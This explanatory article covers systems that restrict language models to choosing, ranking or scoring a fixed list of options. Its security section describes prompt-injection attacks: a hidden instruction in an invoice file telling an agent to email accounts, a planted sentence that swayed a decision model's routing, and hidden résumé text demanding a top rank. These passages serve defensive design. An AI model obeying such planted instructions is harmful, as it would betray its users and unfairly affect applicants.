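# Limiting language models to ranking a fixed list of options in automated decisions

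## What does it mean to let a model rank options but not propose them?

Some automated systems give a language model a fixed list of possible answers and do not let it add its own. A person or an earlier program writes the list. The model picks one answer, ranks them all or gives each a number, and ordinary software acts on the result. Developers use this arrangement to sort customer messages and to steer software agents (programs that work through a task over many steps). Since September 2026, several companies have sold models that can only work this way.

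A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one; the surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the probability of a whole reply y to an input x as a product over its T tokens:

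p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A reply of T tokens therefore takes T runs of the model, and it can be any string. That freedom is usually useful to a human reader, but a program that issues refunds needs one of a few known values. Instead it gets a paragraph, which may recommend two remedies or name one that the shop does not offer. The developer has to extract the answer from the text, check that it is a legal value, and handle failures in either step. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026) describes teams that add parsers, format checks and retries to a model for this reason.

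A text answer also doesn't show the probability the model assigned to it. A program that sees only "yes" or "no" could estimate that probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Roitman calculates that getting within ε of the underlying probability with 95% confidence takes about 0.96/ε² runs in the worst case, or 385 runs for a margin of five percentage points and 9,604 for a margin of one. The arithmetic is right, but this is the most wasteful method, since a developer who can see the model's next-token probabilities can often get a usable figure from a single run.

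### A damaged parcel

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her parcel arrived crushed and the lamp inside is cracked. She attaches a photo and says she needs a lamp by Friday. The shop allows four responses: refund, replace, escalate (pass the case to an employee) and ask for more information. These four responses are the *option list*, the fixed set of answers the system gives the model for one decision. The *state* is the case material the model reads before judging the options. Here it includes the message, the photo, the order record and perhaps the shop's returns policy.

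The model can answer in three forms. The figures below are invented.

| Output | What the model returns | For the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | One option | replace |
| Ranking | All the options in order | replace, refund, ask for more information, escalate |
| Score | A number for each option | replace 0.62, refund 0.24, ask for more information 0.09, escalate 0.05 |

Software can sort the numbers into a ranking and take the top entry as the choice, but it cannot recover the ranking from the choice or the numbers from the ranking. If the shop has run out of lamps, a program given only "replace" has no other option to try, while a program given the ranking can move on to the refund. It would need the numbers to tell that replacement led by a wide margin.

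The numbers in this example are probabilities that add up to one. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup. Each request contains a context, a question and a finite set of candidate answers. The model divides a total probability of one among the candidates, and the decision is the candidate with the largest share. Options can also be scored separately. The shop could ask one question about each of the four options, such as "Would a refund be a fair outcome here?", and get 0.8 for the refund and 0.9 for the replacement, because both would be fair. Probabilities that must add up to one show which option ranks highest but not whether it is any good, because they add up to one even when all four options are poor.

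### Proposing, evaluating, executing

The constraint has three parts. First, the four options are the only possible results for this decision, so the model cannot add a fifth remedy, however sensible. Second, the model cannot alter the options, so it cannot return "refund half the price" or "send a new lampshade" in place of the refund or the replacement that the shop defined. Third, other software carries out the result, so if the model returns "refund", no money moves until a payment program reads that word and acts on it.

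These claims rest on a division of labour. Proposing means deciding what goes on the list, evaluating means comparing the listed options given the state, and executing means carrying out the selected option. A chatbot with access to the shop's payment system may do all three itself by thinking of a remedy, choosing it and issuing the payment. Under the constraint, the model only evaluates.

The developer usually writes a further rule that determines how the program acts on the model's evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a program that asks a model whether a customer is requesting a refund. If the model's probability is above, say, 85%, the program asks it which form the customer prefers, with "refund", "store credit" and "unclear" as the options. The developer's code then either tries to process the refund or asks the customer to clarify.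 The model supplies the probabilities, but the developer sets the 85% threshold, and changing it would change which customers go down each path, even with the same model output.

The constraint can apply to only one step of a system. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* describes an unofficial harness (the program that wraps a model and passes its outputs on) in which a language model proposes, a restricted model answers narrow questions, code decides and the host system authorises. The restricted model cannot add to its list of options, even though another model may have written that list a moment before. A later step can also be unrestricted, as in a test that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran on damaged-product claims. Help Net Security reports that one model extracted the facts in 0.46 seconds, a second picked refund or repair in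 0.22 seconds, and a general language model then spent 18.6 seconds writing the reply to the customer. The second model could not invent a remedy, but its restriction did not prevent the general model from promising one in the reply.

The constraint also does not ensure that the model chooses well. A model that returned "escalate" for every parcel would satisfy all three claims. Cloudflare's engineers wrote that the architecture of the fact-extracting model in the same test "makes every answer well formed, not necessarily correct", and the same is true of a model that chooses from a list.

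### From robot skills to decision models

This arrangement predates the products that now use it. In 2022 a robotics team at Google built SayCan, a planner for a robot with a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. A language model rated how probable each skill's description was as the next step towards the user's request. A separate learned component estimated how likely the robot was to complete that skill from its current position. The planner multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, and repeated the process for the next step. The language model never wrote its own plan, and the planner could pass over the skill it rated highest for one the robot was more likely to complete.

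A year later, in their RankGPT work, Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's chat models to reorder search results. They gave the model numbered passages from a search engine and asked it to list the numbers in order of relevance. The instructions did not allow the model to add new documents, but because it wrote its ranking as text, it could still skip a passage or list one twice. Both errors are *off-list output*, which means any output that names something not on the option list and any ranking that omits or repeats an option.

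SayCan and RankGPT both use text generators for a task they weren't designed for. A *decision model* is a model or service built for that task, which returns probabilities over the options it is given and writes no text. The startup TypeSafe AI brought wide attention to the category with a model called Jev. The founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), is dated 14 September, while *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (ETV Bharat, 2026) puts the launch on 15 September and reproduces the founder's public announcement from that day. TypeSafe calls the category "System One models", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2) (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*).

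Almeida's case for the new category rests largely on speed and price. He says Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for the strongest text-writing models, and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. A single decision costs little even with a text-writing model, but an agent that must decide after every step whether to continue, retry or consult a person makes so many decisions that the cost and waiting add up.

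Other companies followed within weeks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two open-source decision models, Clef and Clef-flash, on 1 October. The Clef models generate no text and score every allowed answer in a single pass, according to Cloudflare's *Workers AI Changelog*, and a later Clef model also accepts sound and video as part of the state. OpenAI released a limited preview of its Decisions API, which runs on its GPT-6 Luna model, on 29 September. A public beta opened on 6 October and general availability followed on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The search company Perplexity had introduced a model called Decider before OpenAI's beta, according to *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026). On 22 October, a public leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face ranked 225 models, as Allahyar and colleagues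 report.

*The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compares a decision model to a classifier whose classes are the options in the query. A conventional classifier learns its categories in training, so a shop that adds "repair" to its four responses has to collect examples and train again. With a decision model, the shop types the fifth option and a short description of it into the next request. Whoever writes the request therefore controls the list and can change it with almost no effort.

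### Three types of question

The products share a vocabulary. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation lists three question types, which it calls Noul, Choice and Score. OpenAI's equivalents are predicate, choice and score, and Cloudflare's sample code uses TypeSafe's word "noul". Applied to the parcel, again with invented figures, they look like this:

| Question type | Question about the parcel | Answer |
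|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Noul, predicate) | Does the photo show visible damage? | 0.92 |
| Choice | Which of the four responses fits this case? | replace, with a probability for each of the four |
| Score | How severe is the damage, from 1 to 5? | 4.2 |

In the companies' "score" questions, the options are levels on an ordered scale, and the model places the case itself on that scale rather than giving each option a number. OpenAI's version returns the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives level 3 a probability of 0.1, level 4 a probability of 0.6 and level 5 a probability of 0.3, the answer is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. The result can therefore fall between levels, even though the developer listed only whole numbers. None of the three question types returns a ranking, but a developer can make one by sorting the probabilities that come with a choice, or by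 scoring several cases on the same scale and sorting them by score.

TypeSafe's documentation advises developers to keep each question narrow and combine the answers in code. For example, a program assessing a startup's pitch to investors should ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, rather than ask for one overall rating, and then apply the developer's own formula to the answers. The shop could likewise ask whether the damage is visible, whether the customer has named a remedy and whether she has a deadline. Jev evaluates each question in isolation against the same state, so no answer influences another. This design limits the model's role further, because a formula that people can read and change now determines how much each consideration counts.

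### Where such lists occur

The simplest use is routing messages. In an example from *OpenAI lancia Decisions API*, a customer complains of a double charge, and the model assigns the billing department a probability of 0.95. The program forwards the message automatically if the probability is above the developer's threshold. Otherwise, a person reviews it first.

For an agent, the options are its possible next steps. Allahyar and colleagues list tool selection among the common cases, and Khan and colleagues extend the idea to motor control. In one of their experiments, a decision model lands a simulated spacecraft. At every step, a program describes the craft's situation in words, lists the available actions as options, and applies the action the model rates most probable. The model landed successfully in 18 of 20 attempts without any training on the task, although it chose only one action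 at a time and could not write down a plan.

The same form fits decisions about people. An employer's software can ask a model to rank the applications for a vacancy, and a recruiter then reads the top ten. A housing office can do the same with households waiting for a small number of flats. The options are now people, and the state holds what the office knows about each of them. The whole ranking matters more than the single choice, since a household's place in it may decide whether it gets a flat this year. Omissions matter more too. An applicant missing from a ranking may drop out of the competition without anybody having rejected her, whereas if a ranking of parcel remedies leaves out "escalate", the program can add it back at the bottom with little harm.

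## Which rules make up the constraint?

Telling a model to choose only from a list, as the RankGPT prompts did, does not make the list binding. The constraint has to sit in the software and procedures around the model, where it comes down to six rules:

1. Someone fixes the option list and records it before the model reads the case.
2. Someone has judged every option on it acceptable to carry out.
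3. The model returns an identifier for an option and no other text.
4. Ordinary code maps the identifier to an action, and may reject it.
5. The results of actions do not flow back into the model.
6. The developer states in advance what happens on a tie or when confidence is low.

Many working systems follow only some of these rules. The fifth is especially hard to follow for an agent that needs the result of its last step.

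### Writing the list

If the list can still change after a case arrives, details of the case can influence what goes on it. For example, if a program drew up the parcel remedies after reading the customer's email, the email could affect which remedies appeared, even if the software strictly limited the model to those remedies. Without a record of the list, nobody can check later whether an answer was on it at the time.

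*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for software agents that keeps such a record. A slow reasoning model writes a list of several upcoming actions in full, such as the exact commands to compile a program and then test it. The software computes a hash of this list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. A separate selector later picks actions from the list. For each action that runs, the log holds the hash, the action's identifier, the exact command and the tool's result, so an auditor can compare what ran with what was on the list. The model writes the list partway through a task, but finishes it before the results that the selector uses to choose come in.

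Other agents fix less in advance. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), one model writes several candidate actions at every turn and a selector returns the number of one of them. The selector cannot add a candidate, but no person has seen the candidates. *Sequential Discrete Action Selection via Blocking Conditions and Resolutions* (Merz Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita, 2024) fixes more in advance for a simulated household robot. A program rebuilds the list at every step from a defined set of actions, so a person can review the set and the program before the robot starts.

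"Acceptable" in the second rule is a weaker requirement than "correct". The reviewer has to ask whether the shop could tolerate an option if the model picked it in the wrong case, because eventually it will. The shop can tolerate a mistaken refund, which costs it the price of a lamp. "Close the customer's account" may be a fair response to proven fraud, but if the shop could not tolerate doing this to an honest customer, it should leave the option off the list, because the model can wrongly pick any option that is on it.

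### From identifier to action

If a model can return only an identifier, such as "refund" or "option 2", its output can't include a web link, a promise or an instruction to the next program that reads it, as prose could. The language model in Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues' planner replies in ordinary text and puts its selected action between dollar signs. A program then extracts the action and has to handle answers that were not among the candidates. Jiang and colleagues' selector can only return the identifier of an eligible action or abstain.

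Code then makes the final decision. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) gives an example from Allie Laabs of TypeSafe, in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while application code checks whether she is eligible and applies the refund limit. The model cannot raise the limit, however confident it is, because it is not asked about the limit.

Some checks can only run after the model has picked. Stately makes software in which an agent moves between named states when certain events occur. The software first narrows the candidates to events that the current state accepts. A further condition may depend on details attached to an event, so the software tests it after the model chooses. If the model's picks keep failing until the retries run out, the program receives an error. The developer must decide how to handle that error, for example by sending the case to a person.

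Rejecting bad actions does not by itself create the constraint. *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (2025) uses the opposite arrangement, in which a language model proposes actions, a rule-based simulation rejects the invalid ones, and the system then refines them. Such a filter stops the actions its rules forbid, but it may let through an action that the rules' author never thought of. A fixed list excludes any action that nobody thought of.

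### The action-selector pattern

The fifth rule comes from security research. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a file, and the model follows them instead of doing its job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the simplest design, the *action-selector pattern*, the model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, software carries them out, and the model never receives the results.

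Suppose a user asks an assistant to open her latest invoice, and the file contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email her accounts to a stranger. An ordinary agent reads the file and may obey. An action selector picks "open latest invoice" before the file is opened and never sees the contents, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to spot the instruction. This matters because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue, training a model to resist such injections helps but can't guarantee that it will.

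The guarantee covers text returned by actions but not the request itself, which in the parcel case is a stranger's email. A sentence in that email can still make the model choose a different listed remedy. Tech Trenches describes a test in which a sentence claiming that a support lead had already decided changed where Jev routed support tickets 65% of the time. The constraint held throughout, because Jev can only return listed answers. When the model has to read untrusted case material, the shop's protection comes from its review of the options and the checks in its code. An automatic refund based only on what a stranger wrote would break Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle.

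This restriction makes the system less flexible. One of their case studies is an assistant that handles requests such as finding all tax-related PDF files and moving them to a folder. If the developer hard-codes the commands, the model cannot open a file to see whether it concerns tax, and the developer has to anticipate every useful command. This removes most of the benefit of using a language model. An action selector also cannot look up whether a lamp is in stock and then choose between a replacement and a refund. The shop's code would have to check the stock first and include the answer in the state.

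### A chatbot and a pile of résumés

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. The retailer's own documents are fairly trustworthy, so the main danger comes from what customers type. A customer might paste in a malicious prompt that makes the chatbot fetch her data and leak it through a link. A prankster might get it to insult the company and post a screenshot.

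A first defence is to use a yes/no classifier to check whether each message is about furniture before passing it to the chatbot. An attacker can get past the classifier by putting a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message, since it labels the message as a whole.

The action-selector version uses a list of requests that a genuine customer might make. Software turns the incoming message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of each listed request using cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as two texts get closer in meaning. For example, a customer might write "cancel the sofa I ordered, then write a poem about how awful your shop is". In this invented case, the message scores 0.84 against "cancel my latest order" and 0.35 against "what are your opening hours?". If the threshold is 0.8, the software runs the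 listed cancellation and returns the result. It doesn't write the poem, because the program that carries out the cancellation never receives the customer's words.

This design rejects reasonable requests that resemble nothing on the list. An attacker can also craft a message whose embedding lands near the wrong request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that risk because they presume every listed request is safe to execute. But cancelling an order is safe only if the software has confirmed who the customer is and that the order is hers, and even then a wrong match would cancel an order she wanted. If the shop wants a model to phrase the reply, the software can first delete the customer's message and pass on only the cleaned-up request and its result.

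A résumé-screening assistant cannot avoid untrusted text, because its job is to read résumés. An applicant may use tiny or white letters to hide an instruction to name her the best candidate, or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. If one model reads all the résumés together, that instruction can affect every applicant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore have a language model write the criteria, and a separate copy of the model then reads each résumé. Each copy returns only scores, or facts in a fixed format such as years of experience. A final step combines these results and shows the recruiter a shortlist of the top résumés.

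When the model scores each résumé separately, a hidden instruction can inflate the score of the résumé that contains it but cannot change any other score. It can still push other applicants down the ranking. If K is 10 and a dishonest applicant jumps from fortieth place to first, the applicant in tenth place drops to eleventh and the recruiter never sees her. Separate scoring also prevents the model from comparing two candidates directly.

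### Ties and low confidence

If "refund" and "replace" both score 0.41 and the developer has not written a rule for ties, the program may choose whichever is listed first, because functions that find the largest number commonly return the first one they meet. That hardly matters when the choice concerns a lamp, but list order would be a poor reason to give one household a flat ahead of another. Older AI systems treated ties more explicitly. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes Soar, an architecture from the 1980s in which hand-written rules propose actions, rank them and carry out the best. If no action is valid or several tie, Soar registers an "impasse" and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

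Low confidence is usually handled with a cutoff. According to PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?*, TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action when confidence is above 0.9 and human review when it is below 0.5. Developers must decide how to handle scores in between.

The cutoff strongly affects how many answers the software accepts and how many of those are wrong. In Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess*, a decision model sorted 3,000 financial complaints into seven categories. With a cutoff of 0.8, the software would have accepted 2,340 answers, of which 6.75% disagreed with the category on record. Snowflake had also chosen a cutoff of about 0.906 beforehand, using 300 other complaints and aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. With that cutoff, the software accepted 1,524 answers, of which 3.61% disagreed with the record, and sent the other 49% of complaints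 to review. Nobody had independently checked the recorded categories, so some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the records. Snowflake's procedure also treats answers with equal scores the same way and sends failed requests and invalid answers to review.

The treatment of doubtful cases can weaken the constraint. When the selector in Jiang and colleagues' system abstains, the case goes back to the slow reasoning model, which has more freedom because it may write new actions. A shop that sends doubtful parcels to an employee also lets someone invent a fifth remedy, but a person then makes the decision. A fallback option such as "escalate" lets the model make the same referral itself.

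### Loosening the rule

The strictest version offers only fixed actions. A looser version offers prewritten templates with blanks, such as a database query in which the model fills in the product and the year. The shop might replace "refund" with "refund __ euros". If the blank accepts whole amounts from 1 to 40, one option becomes forty, though code can still check the amount against a limit. A free-text blank, such as a note to the customer, loosens the constraint further, because nobody can review every possible note in advance and hidden instructions in the case material can now influence what the note says. Jiang and colleagues rule out blanks. They treat an action as eligible only if all its details are already fixed, the step before it is complete and its stated condition holds.

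Developers also have to decide what happens between the model's output and the action. In the résumé case, a recruiter reads the shortlist and can reject everyone on it. The prior review of options then matters less, because she judges every candidate on the shortlist before anything happens, although she doesn't see the others. In other systems, software carries out the top-ranked option immediately. The agent in *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) works this way, executing the action that the decision model scores highest at each step. The prior review then also has to rule out options that a person would have rejected. This system doesn't follow the fifth rule either, because the model's input for each choice includes summaries of the results of earlier actions.

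Whether a model may fill in blanks is a separate choice from whether its actions run automatically. Jiang and colleagues' system runs actions without human approval but allows no blanks, while a shop could let a model fill in refund amounts and have an employee approve each one.

### Combining the model's score with another

A developer can also reduce the model's influence by counting its score as only one factor in the result. SayCan, the robot planner from 2022, is the clearest early case. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, started from the problem that a language model knows a great deal about cleaning up spills and nothing about what is in front of the robot. Their formula therefore discounts the model's rating of each skill by the skill's chance of success:

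combined score = p(skill is a useful next step | request) × p(skill succeeds | current situation)

A value function, trained on practice attempts, estimates the chance that each skill will succeed in a given situation. Multiplying by this chance assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose a user asks the robot to wipe up a spilled drink and no sponge is in view. With invented figures for three skills:

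| Skill | Usefulness (language model) | Chance of success (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Go to the table | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The model rated picking up the sponge 2.5 times as useful as going to the table, but the value function rated going to the table nine times as likely to succeed. This second factor reversed the model's order, so the robot went to the table. When the two factors favor different skills, the model's preference holds only if its ratio is larger than the value function's.

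Multiplying the scores also means that a near-zero value for either one effectively rules out a skill. The language model can therefore still block almost any skill, even though it can't choose one alone. In a weighted sum, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on the other. If the usefulness score counts for 80% and the chance of success for 20%, the totals are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.34, and the robot reaches for a sponge that it has a one-in-ten chance of picking up. The choice of formula can thus matter as much as the weights. TypeSafe AI advises combining answers in code, partly because a developer can then change a weight without rewriting the model's instructions.

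SayCan's list held 551 skills across seven families, such as picking things up and opening drawers, and Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 real-world tasks. Adding the success estimates nearly doubled performance. SayCan also largely followed the fifth rule. After each step, the software added the name of the chosen skill to the language model's input. Only the value function received the new situation, so the language model's input never included whether the skill had worked.

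Later systems have tended to bring this information closer to the model that chooses. In Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues' planner, code limits the list to actions that could achieve the goal or remove whatever is blocking it. If the robot needs milk that it cannot see, the options are to look around or to open the refrigerator, the freezer or the oven. The language model picks one, no second score can overrule it, and a description of any failure goes into its next prompt. *Select-to-Act* (2026) moves the estimate into training instead. Its selector picks instructions for a separate component that controls the movements, and is trained using a learned prediction of how well each instruction will turn out.

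In Lai and colleagues' system, a program predicts the next state and reward for each available action, and the decision model reads these predictions before choosing. How much weight the model gives them depends on its training, whereas SayCan used a fixed formula. On simulated household tasks, the predictions, written advice and a memory of past steps together raised one decision model's success rate from 46% to 86%. The gain depended heavily on which models were paired. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the supporting material for Jev, success on one set of navigation tasks fell from 29% to 26%.

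## How does software keep the model to the list?

A developer can ask the model to return only an option's identifier, reject any reply that isn't one, or build the software so that the model can't output anything else. The stronger methods guarantee more, but most also discard information the shop might want.

### Asking, checking and retrying

The weakest method is to list the options in the prompt, for example "Reply with refund, replace, escalate or ask for more information". This makes the listed answers more probable but, as with the RankGPT prompts, doesn't guarantee that the model will give one of them. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six openly available models to reply in formats such as JSON, a notation for data that programs can read, and only 55.7% of the replies were valid.

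A program can also compare each reply with the list and run the model again if nothing matches. No off-list reply then reaches the payment program, but it may never get an answer. If each reply is on the list with probability q, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, ten attempts all fail 35% of the time. Retrying also depends on the software drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token, the same prompt will usually produce the same bad reply.

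Retrying is slow, but it doesn't distort the relative probabilities of the listed options. If "refund" is twice as probable as "replace", it will appear about twice as often among the accepted answers. The developer can also use the number of failed attempts to estimate how much of the model's probability lies off the list.

### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding prevents an off-list reply instead of rejecting it afterwards. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a listed option and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the calculation, which in simplified notation is:

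Z = the sum of p(t) over all permitted tokens t

new p(t) = p(t) / Z if t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by Z, or *renormalising*, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again. The software then picks a token and repeats the process until it has spelled out an option. Every finished output is therefore on the list, but an unfinished one may not be, for example if the reply hits a length limit. With blocking switched on, the share of valid replies in Lee and colleagues' tests rose only to 92.2%.

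Blocking one token at a time can also change which option wins. Suppose a shop's list contains "refund", "replace", "escalate" and "ask", but the model's most probable answer is "repair", which the shop doesn't offer. The model writes "repair", "refund" and "replace" as "re" plus a second token. As the first token, "re" has a probability of 0.45, "escalate" 0.04 and "ask" 0.01. After "re", "pair" has a probability of 0.96, and "fund" and "place" have 0.02 each. Software that picks the most probable allowed token at each step would choose "re", then block "pair" and end up with "refund" or "replace". Each of those has an overall probability of 0.009, lower than the 0.04 for "escalate".

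| Option | Model's own probability | After blocking token by token | After rescaling whole options |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| replace | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| escalate | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| ask for more information | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Among the listed options, the model rated "escalate" highest by a wide margin. But the software has to permit "re" at the first step because two options begin with it, and those two then share the probability the model gave to "repair", which isn't on the list. Lee and colleagues call this kind of blocking myopic because it doesn't look ahead to the permitted continuations. They note that for a complicated format, sampling from the properly rescaled distribution is intractable, so researchers have to approximate it. With four options, the shop can easily avoid the problem by giving them identifiers that start with different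 tokens, or by having the program calculate the probability of each whole option, as in the last column.

### The missing 90%

Renormalising has another drawback, which better identifiers don't fix. The next table shows invented first-token probabilities for two parcels, assuming each option starts with a different token.

| First token of | Parcel 1, before | Parcel 2, before | Both parcels, after renormalising |
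|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.095 | 0.9310 | 0.95 |
| replace | 0.003 | 0.0294 | 0.03 |
| escalate | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |
| ask for more information | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |
| anything off the list | 0.900 | 0.0200 | (removed) |

Before renormalising, the total probability on the list, Z, was 0.10 for the first parcel and 0.98 for the second. After renormalising, the two parcels look identical, and both would clear the cutoff of 0.9 that TypeSafe suggests for automatic action. The cutoff can't catch the difference because the software applies it after renormalising. A developer who controls the decoding can log Z to distinguish the parcels without extra computation.

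A low Z can mean that the model favoured a different remedy or that it would have worded its answer differently. The missing 90% might be on "repair", or on "The", as the start of "The best response is a refund". The developer has to check which blocked tokens were probable to tell these cases apart. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that models put more probability on the offered answers when the prompt lists them and includes even one worked example, but that this didn't reliably make the models more accurate. Z is therefore useful for spotting cases that need a closer look, but a high Z doesn't show that the answer is right.

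### Scoring the words of each option

The software can also skip writing altogether. It appends each option to the prompt in turn and reads off how probable the model finds that exact text. SayCan rated its robot skills this way. The probability of an option is the product of its token probabilities, and programs usually add logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers become too small to handle:

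log p(option | prompt) = log p(token₁ | prompt) + log p(token₂ | prompt, token₁) + …

Ordinary code then picks the option with the highest total. It cannot return an off-list answer because it compares only the listed options. The software must do one calculation per option, although it can reuse its work on the shared prompt.

The totals depend on how the shop words its options. Each extra token multiplies the probability by at most one, so long options tend to lose. Suppose "refund" is one token with a probability of 0.04, and the four tokens of "ask for more information" have probabilities of 0.08, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The longer option starts with the more probable word, but its total is only 0.024. Some of its probability has gone to other ways of saying the same thing, such as "ask her for details". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In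 its example, if the list includes only one of "computer" and "PC", the missing word still takes some of the listed word's probability. An option with an unusual wording can therefore lose even when its remedy is the most probable across all wordings.

A simple correction divides each option's total log probability by its number of tokens. Here that gives −3.22 for "refund" and −0.94 for "ask for more information", so the longer option now ranks well ahead. This can overcorrect, because the later words of a stock phrase are easy to predict whatever the case is about, and they raise the phrase's average.

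Holtzman and colleagues instead compare each option's probability with how probable it would be anyway in that kind of task:

corrected score = log p(option | this case) − log p(option | a generic prompt for the task)

If a generic prompt such as "The shop's response is" gives "refund" a probability of 0.05 and "ask for more information" 0.01, the first is slightly less probable than usual for this parcel and the second is more than twice as probable. The second option therefore wins because of the case, not its length. The correction consistently improved the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that Holtzman and colleagues tested. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that such corrections can be useless or harmful for some models, so a shop would have to test one on its own cases before relying on it.

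### Reading off a letter

The letter read-out avoids the wording problem by giving every option a single-letter label. The prompt lists "A refund, B replace, C escalate, D ask for more information" and ends with "Answer: (". The software runs the model once, looks up the next-token probabilities of A, B, C and D, and rescales them to sum to 1. The options' descriptions still affect these probabilities, but a longer description no longer lowers an option's score.

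The read-out gives the same guarantee as likelihood scoring and needs only one run for the whole list. However, the developer needs access to the token probabilities, which not every provider offers. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), the paper that introduced RankGPT, gives this as a reason for asking GPT-4 to write out its rankings. The read-out also discards any probability on tokens other than the four letters, so it can hide the missing 90%, as constrained decoding can. It also introduces a new weakness, since the result can depend on which letter an option gets.

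### An output layer with nothing else in it

Developers can build the letter read-out into a decision model's network, as Allahyar and colleagues did for GLiDE. They started from a language model whose last layer scores about 248,000 tokens and replaced that layer with one that scores 255 option codes (the 26 letters, followed by two-letter codes). A question can therefore have at most 255 options.

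The network turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the software keeps only the vector at the final position, h, which holds 5,120 numbers. Multiplying h by a matrix W with one row per code gives 255 scores. The software throws away the scores of unused codes and applies a *softmax* to the rest, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(option k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

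For example, scores of 3.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.2 give probabilities of 0.64, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04. Allahyar and colleagues copied the rows of W from the original layer, so before further training, GLiDE gave option A the same score that the language model had given the token "A".

In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes option A without information from B, C or D. Allahyar and colleagues also removed this restriction from 16 of the 64 layers, which lets the model compare the options directly. The change left the model unable to write text. This is a stronger guarantee than a letter read-out gives, because the model underlying a letter read-out can still write text, and a careless change to the surrounding code could allow it to do so.

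However, GLiDE's new layer doesn't compute the probability of off-list tokens, which a developer can still check with a letter read-out. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Four poor remedies can therefore get the same probabilities as four good ones.

The guarantee also covers only one question at a time, because GLiDE answers the questions in a request separately. If the shop asks "Should we refund?" and "Should we replace?" as two yes/no questions, both answers may be yes, and the customer gets both a refund and a new lamp. Allahyar and colleagues advise developers to enforce rules about how answers combine in the software that processes them, or to merge the questions into a single choice.

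The layer also does not determine how good the choices are. Drex Max and GLiDE V1.2 have the same base model, layer changes and 255-code output, but they were trained differently. Drex Max scored 66.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and GLiDE V1.2 scored 71.5.

### From one choice to a whole order

A ranking can also omit or repeat an option. The risk depends on whether the model writes the order itself or code assembles it from the model's answers to smaller questions.

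| Method | Question to the model | Calls for 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | How good is this option? | 100 |
| Pairwise | Which of these two is better? | 4,950 for every pair; several hundred with a sorting algorithm |
| Setwise | Which of these few is best? | 33 to find the top option, using sets of four |
| Listwise | What is the right order? | 1 if everything fits; 9 for one pass with windows of 20 |

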